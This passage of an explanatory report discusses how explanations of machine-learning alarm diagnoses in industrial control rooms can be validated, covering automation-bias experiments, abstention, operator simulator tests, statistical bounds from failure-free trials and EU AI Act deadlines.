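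The network diagnosed 85.76% of the test cases correctly. The second model flagged 88.06% of the wrong diagnoses as untrustworthy, along with 3.15% of the right ones. Those figures imply that 98% of the unflagged diagnoses were correct, which would be a substantial improvement for an operator who can investigate the flagged cases by other means. A later journal version, *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI* (Shin, Bae and Lee, 2025), reports flagging about 80% of wrong diagnoses.

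Software that compares an attribution with many others can therefore detect a warning sign that a person looking at one attribution could hardly see. However, the errors in the 2024 test came from noise, and all 15 events were in the training data. A new fault might affect the network in the same way as a familiar one and produce a familiar explanation. A consistent explanation can also be wrong. If a network always relies on an irrelevant service-water reading to diagnose a tube leak, the second model will learn to treat that reliance as normal.

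Other designs show operators evidence of whether current conditions are familiar to the model. VIPER displays each diagnosis with its confidence and plots current readings against their history. It also links trends to the operations log, because a large change may come from a planned action, such as switching off a pump. For start-ups and shutdowns, this link to the log could be more reliable than a statistical check, since staff know when they have begun one.

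*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) attaches a trust report to each prediction of a turbine's emissions. One example report gives a trust score of 65, a trust level of "medium" and the Mahalanobis distance. It also shows that no input is outside its range and lists reasons such as moderate disagreement between models. On data with known emissions, the average error rose as the trust level fell. But those data came from operating conditions seen in training, so few predictions received low trust. The evidence is therefore weakest for low-trust predictions, where an operator would most need the report to be reliable.

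### Whether people heed a warning

People respond to such warnings, at least in online experiments. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked participants to adjust an AI's numerical predictions. The ideal adjustment was larger for cases unlike the training data. Participants who saw both kinds of case adjusted the predictions too similarly, and their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

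A warning that a case had values outside the norm cut this deviation by 35% on average. An endorsement of familiar cases cut it by 28%, and using both cut it by 49%. The benefit persisted in a further experiment that included cases only just outside the training range.

Telling control room operators that a model is "within tested conditions" calls for some caution. The message may rest on the same calculation as the absence of a warning, but it sounds like a positive finding. In the Tennessee Eastman test, a message based on one of the standard methods would have reassured operators about more than half of the new-fault cases.

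Park and colleagues showed 192 members of the public a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their data resembled the training data. Participants reported more trust in results with high scores and less in those with low scores. The study used hypothetical medical results and measured stated trust, so it doesn't show whether an operator would act on such a score during an emergency.

### The cost of giving no diagnosis

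Instead of adding a warning, the software can abstain, meaning it withholds the diagnosis and leaves the decision to the operator. This prevents automation bias towards that diagnosis, but it also removes help when the plant is behaving strangely.

Abstention helps only when the operator would be more accurate alone than with the model. Suppose an operator is right 50% of the time alone and, when using the model, accepts 90% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time outside its domain, joint accuracy is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 41\%$, so the operator is better off without it. But if the model is still right 70% of the time, joint accuracy is 69%, and abstaining makes things worse. A novelty check can't distinguish these cases because it measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how accurate the model is on it.

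The calculation also assumes that someone who hears "no diagnosis" behaves like someone who never had an AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians using written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and the AI predicted each condition separately. In the abstaining version, the software replaced all the wrong predictions and a few right ones with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would abstain.

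| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Overall accuracy was not significantly lower than with no AI, but clinicians missed significantly more treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions the AI did mention may also have come to mind more easily. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had.

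An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people scored 60.4% when they knew that the AI had deferred to them and 57.4% when they did not know. They also scored higher when they could not see its prediction (60.2%) than when they could (57.8%). Jabbour and colleagues point out that the AI in that conservation task gave only one answer per case, so it showed either everything or nothing. An alarm screen is more like the medical task. If it shows "feed normal, pump normal" and leaves the cooling system blank, an operator may easily assume that the cooling system is normal too.

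The software can avoid that by keeping the alarm and withholding only the diagnosis. To give the operator a starting point for the reading with a nearly shut valve and a high flow, it might display "Cause unknown: readings match no known fault. Valve may be leaking or flow meter wrong. Check outlet temperature." These suggestions should come from the design of the plant, because the model has no training examples of such readings. For instance, a heat balance still holds with a new feedstock if engineers update the heat of reaction. During a start-up, it needs an extra term for the heat that warms the reactor itself.

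## Testing explanations before operators rely on them

A message such as "Cause unknown: readings match no known fault" may seem clear to the engineer who wrote it but lead an operator to think that nothing is wrong. Engineers can catch such misreadings by testing the display before they install it, provided they decide in advance what result would make them reject it. For the cooling loop, each of the five failures can become such a test.

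| Failure | What the engineers do | The explanation fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Change readings one at a time and rerun the model | The score changes in a way that contradicts the explanation |
| Association taken for a cause | Inject known faults in a simulator | It names only a wrong cause, or its suggested action heats the reactor |
| Unhelpful | Have operators handle similar events with and without it | They choose the right action no more often and no sooner |
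| Too much attention | Put the cooling event among 40 alarms in ten minutes | Operators act later with it, or miss more of the other alarms |
| Overtrust | Show wrong diagnoses and run an untested feedstock | Operators accept wrong diagnoses more often with it |

### Tests without operators

Engineers can run the first two tests on a computer and reject poor explanations before taking up an operator's time.

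The faithfulness test checks each statement about the model by rerunning the model. If the engineer changes only the cooling water's outlet temperature, by five degrees, the model's score stays at 0.90. The sentence "Cooling water leaving the jacket is off its normal temperature: cooling impaired" therefore fails as an explanation of the alarm. The attribution "reactor temperature 56%, valve opening 44%" passes if recalculating the shares from the model's scores for the normal and actual readings gives the same percentages. The engineers have to choose the baseline and the replacement rule before testing, because either choice can change the correct answer.

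For the causal test, the engineers inject the faults themselves, since the cause recorded in an old maintenance log may be wrong. Warm inlet water and a drifting reactor thermometer give similar readings at first, so an explanation that names both should pass. But an explainer could always pass by listing every possible cause, so the engineers can also score whether it narrows the list when the data allow. For example, an outlet reading of 37 °C makes warm water much more likely than a faulty thermometer, so an explanation that uses this reading should put warm water first.

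The simulator can also carry out the suggested action. If the display recommends returning the valve to 40%, doing so heats the simulated reactor, and the explanation fails the test even if it described the model perfectly. This test covers only the faults that someone thought to inject.

### Tests with operators

Suppose the plant can spare 12 operators. Each handles five kinds of event on a simulator:

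1. The inlet water is warm and the model diagnoses it correctly.
2. The reactor thermometer drifts and the model diagnoses it correctly.
3. The inlet water is warm but the model reports a sticking valve.
4. A new feedstock gives off more heat and the model reports a cooling fault.
5. The inlet water is warm, the diagnosis is correct, and 39 other alarms arrive within the same ten minutes, one of them for an unrelated gas leak.

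Every operator handles each kind of event twice, once with the explanation and once without, in two versions with slightly different numbers. Half the operators get the explanation with the first version and half with the second, and the order varies, so neither practice nor an easier version favours the explanation. The alarm names the model's diagnosis both times, so any difference in performance is due to the reasons given for the diagnosis rather than the diagnosis itself. The formaldehyde-plant experiment could not separate these two effects. At half an hour per event, each operator spends five hours on the simulator.

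The engineers record whether the operator takes the right action before the valve is fully open, and how long the operator takes to act. During the alarm flood, they also ask the operator about the state of the plant, because people in the formaldehyde experiment lost situational awareness without noticing. They count how often operators reject correct diagnoses as well as how often they accept wrong ones. Otherwise, a display that led operators to reject every diagnosis would pass the overtrust test.

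The model is wrong in two of the five test events, far more often than a plant would tolerate, so operators may be warier in the test than they would be at work. Starting with a run of routine alarms that the model diagnoses correctly would reduce this problem. The mammogram experiment used such a run, but ten correct answers can't build the same habits as two years of working with a system that is nearly always right.

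### Scoring the action separately from the diagnosis

An operator can diagnose the warm water correctly and still do the wrong thing, so the test should score diagnosis and action separately. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that does this for advice from language models. One of its two simulated plants is a jacket-cooled reactor much like the one in the cooling loop.

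The framework evaluates a structured record of the advice, which includes the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already made and a fallback. The record has to pass five checks:

1. It is complete and matches the description of the plant.
2. Its evidence is available, valid and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. It shows enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
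4. The action is admissible, meaning that the adviser has the authority for it and it follows the procedures.
5. The action has no unacceptable physical consequences within a set time.

A record that fails any check gets no overall score. The others get

$$A = 0.15s_1 + 0.15s_2 + 0.20s_3 + 0.30s_4 + 0.20s_5,$$

where the $s$ values run from 0 to 1 and rate the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the admissibility of the action, its physical consequences and its usefulness compared with other acceptable actions. Without the pass-or-fail checks, an action with a disastrous physical outcome could still score 0.70 by being perfect in every other respect.

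In the cooling loop, closing the valve to 40% would fail the fifth check whatever the diagnosis. The advice "Cause unclear, measure the inlet pipe and inform the supervisor" could pass without naming a cause, because verifying, waiting and escalating count as proper actions under the framework when the evidence is weak. The plant's profile sets how long the consequences must stay acceptable, so a language model can't make its advice look safe by choosing a period that ends before the reactor overheats.

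Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model yet. Both plant profiles come from the same project, and no cases are held back, so a developer could tune a system to pass them. The framework evaluates the advice, not what a person does after reading it, and Misra and colleagues leave automation bias, alarm fatigue and situation awareness to studies with operators. Engineers could connect the framework to such studies by applying its last two checks to the actions operators take with and without the explanation.

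### Checking how operators read the display

Before the full test, a few shorter sessions can reveal misunderstandings that are easy to fix. Brorsson and colleagues used three measures with 14 control-room operators. In subjective comparison, operators described each part of the display aloud and then compared the parts. In forward simulation, operators used the explanations to predict a hidden forecast. The researchers measured subjective satisfaction with interviews and a five-point questionnaire.

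The operators described the display before anyone explained it, which revealed gaps in their understanding that an introduction by the facilitators could have hidden. The comparison also showed that a designer could cut the detailed weights for particular sensors and moments, since these mostly repeated the importance matrix. The facilitators watched for wrong clicks and long silences, then asked what had caused them.

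Because most operators had forecast the process instead of the model's output, Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect. In the cooling loop, some hidden scores should therefore come from cases where the reactor is warming but the model's score stays low. An operator who predicts a low score in these cases has learned something about the model, whereas one who predicts a high score is probably judging the plant.

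Such sessions are useful for improving a display before testing it, but they don't measure decisions, so they are a poor basis for approving it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the 12 operators handle all 60 events with the explanation and make no serious mistake. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

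$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an explanation misleads no operator in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 trials the bound is about 5%, so the explanation might still mislead an operator one time in twenty. A single failure in those 60 trials raises the bound to nearly 8%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

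The 60 trials also mix five kinds of event, and only 12 involve a false diagnosis of a sticking valve. Even if operators reject the diagnosis in all 12, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which they would accept it is 22%. An explanation that led operators to accept this wrong diagnosis one time in ten would still have a 28% chance of causing no errors in 12 trials.

The 60 trials are also not independent, because each operator contributes five. An operator who checks the outlet temperature in one event will probably check it in the others. A common correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are. With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 60 trials count as about 20 independent ones, and the bound rises to 14%. If each person always behaved the same way, they would count as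 12. Engineers can't estimate $\rho$ from a record without failures, because everyone's results are the same.

Adding operators to a test helps more than adding trials per operator, but a plant may have only a dozen operators. If everyone who will use the display takes part, the engineers don't have to generalise to other people, only to other days and events. Waiting for evidence from normal operation is slow. At one serious alarm a week, it takes almost six years to collect 300 alarms without a failure.

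Small tests are much better at showing that an explanation is bad than at showing that it is good. If the true failure rate were 1%, two or more failures in 12 trials would occur less than 1% of the time, so two failures are a strong reason to reject the display. A small test can also detect only fairly large differences between performance with and without the explanation. Suppose five of the 12 operators fail to handle an event without the explanation but succeed with it, and the other seven have the same outcome either way. If the explanation really made no difference, all five changes would still go in the same direction 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Response times can reveal smaller effects because they can differ even when both operators succeed.

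The tests without operators don't have this shortage. A simulator can run 3,000 faults overnight, and if there were no failures, the bound would be 0.1%. But that bound applies only to the mix of faults the engineers simulated, so runs with warm water provide no evidence about a new feedstock.

### Repairs that cause other failures

When an explanation fails one test, the obvious fix may make it fail another. There is experimental evidence for some of these conflicts, while others are supported only by arguments about how displays work.

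| Change to the display | Intended benefit | Possible harm | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add arguments against the answer | People accept fewer wrong answers | They also accept fewer right ones | Measured on exam questions, small differences |
| Recommend an action and a setting | Faster response | Poorer awareness of the plant | Measured in the formaldehyde plant |
| Replace a dashboard with a chat | Easier access to the evidence | People give up more right answers | Measured on drone alerts, but not tested separately |
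| Add a caveat to every diagnosis | Less overtrust | More reading in an alarm flood | Calculated from reading times |
| Remove unexpected sensors | A simpler display | Operators lose a reason for doubt | Seen in software, not tested with operators |
| Draw a causal diagram | A better guide to the root cause | Operators trust an incomplete diagram | Argued only |

Operators may overlook causes missing from a causal diagram because they are used to relying on engineering drawings. A neat diagram with one arrow from the valve to the reactor looks complete even if it omits the inlet water. Engineers could measure this effect by deliberately leaving a cause out of the diagram and counting how many operators look for causes it doesn't show.

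The extreme case of shortening an explanation is giving none. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes automation whose workings people can see from automation so unobtrusive that people don't notice it. Its warning example of the second kind is an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 that could push the aircraft's nose down. Emails between the developers and the regulator show that the developers designed it to be invisible to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

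Showing operators more information has not reliably helped them. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on a design framework for military decision aids that reveals more of the automation's reasoning at each level. Performance only sometimes improved as predicted. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. The experiments also put different information at the same nominal level, so it is hard to tell what worked. Later experiments have found clearer benefits, but these mixed results are a good reason not to assume that added detail is harmless.

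After any repair, the engineers should therefore repeat all five tests, not just the one that failed. The computer tests take almost no effort to repeat. But the operators will have learned from the first round, so the second round needs new events or new people, and a small plant may soon run out of both.

### What the law requires

The European Union's main requirements are in the AI Act, which imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions to be both concise and complete, which can be hard to reconcile because shortening instructions may mean leaving out information.

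According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's study made no fewer errors when told to verify every recommendation.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For safety components of certain regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.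 The exemption covers a whole model line, so a supplier that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards.

Many alarm explainers may fall outside these rules. Chemical plants are not on the list of critical infrastructure, so the rules would cover the cooling-loop monitor only if it qualified as a safety component of a regulated product. Under the 2026 regulation, a system intended solely to assist users has no safety function. A supplier could claim that an explainer only assists users, but a component still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property.

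The line between high-risk and other systems is difficult to draw even for power grids. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples, which accompany draft guidelines, classify a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. They don't classify a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage as high-risk, partly because a false warning does not itself create an outage. This reasoning leaves out the operator's response. In the same example, operators may switch loads after a warning, so a false one could lead them to disturb a healthy grid. They may also stop looking for problems that the system doesn't report.

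Neither article prescribes testing explanations with operators. Technical standards could add such a test, but according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the only such standard published so far covers quality management. The others for high-risk systems are still in development.

Aviation has its own rules, but the European Commission must now take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The EU's aviation safety agency had already published guidance on machine learning in 2024, which set objectives for how clear and timely an explanation should be for the person using it.

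Nuclear regulators come closest to requiring a test with operators, though their rules are not specific to AI. In the 2012 revision of its human factors guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects applicants to validate a new control-room design by having trained crews run realistic scenarios on a simulator. If the design included explanations of alarms, the crews would use them. But the test measures how well the control room works as a whole, and a skilled crew can succeed despite a misleading explanation. Running some of the same scenarios without the explanations would show whether they helped.
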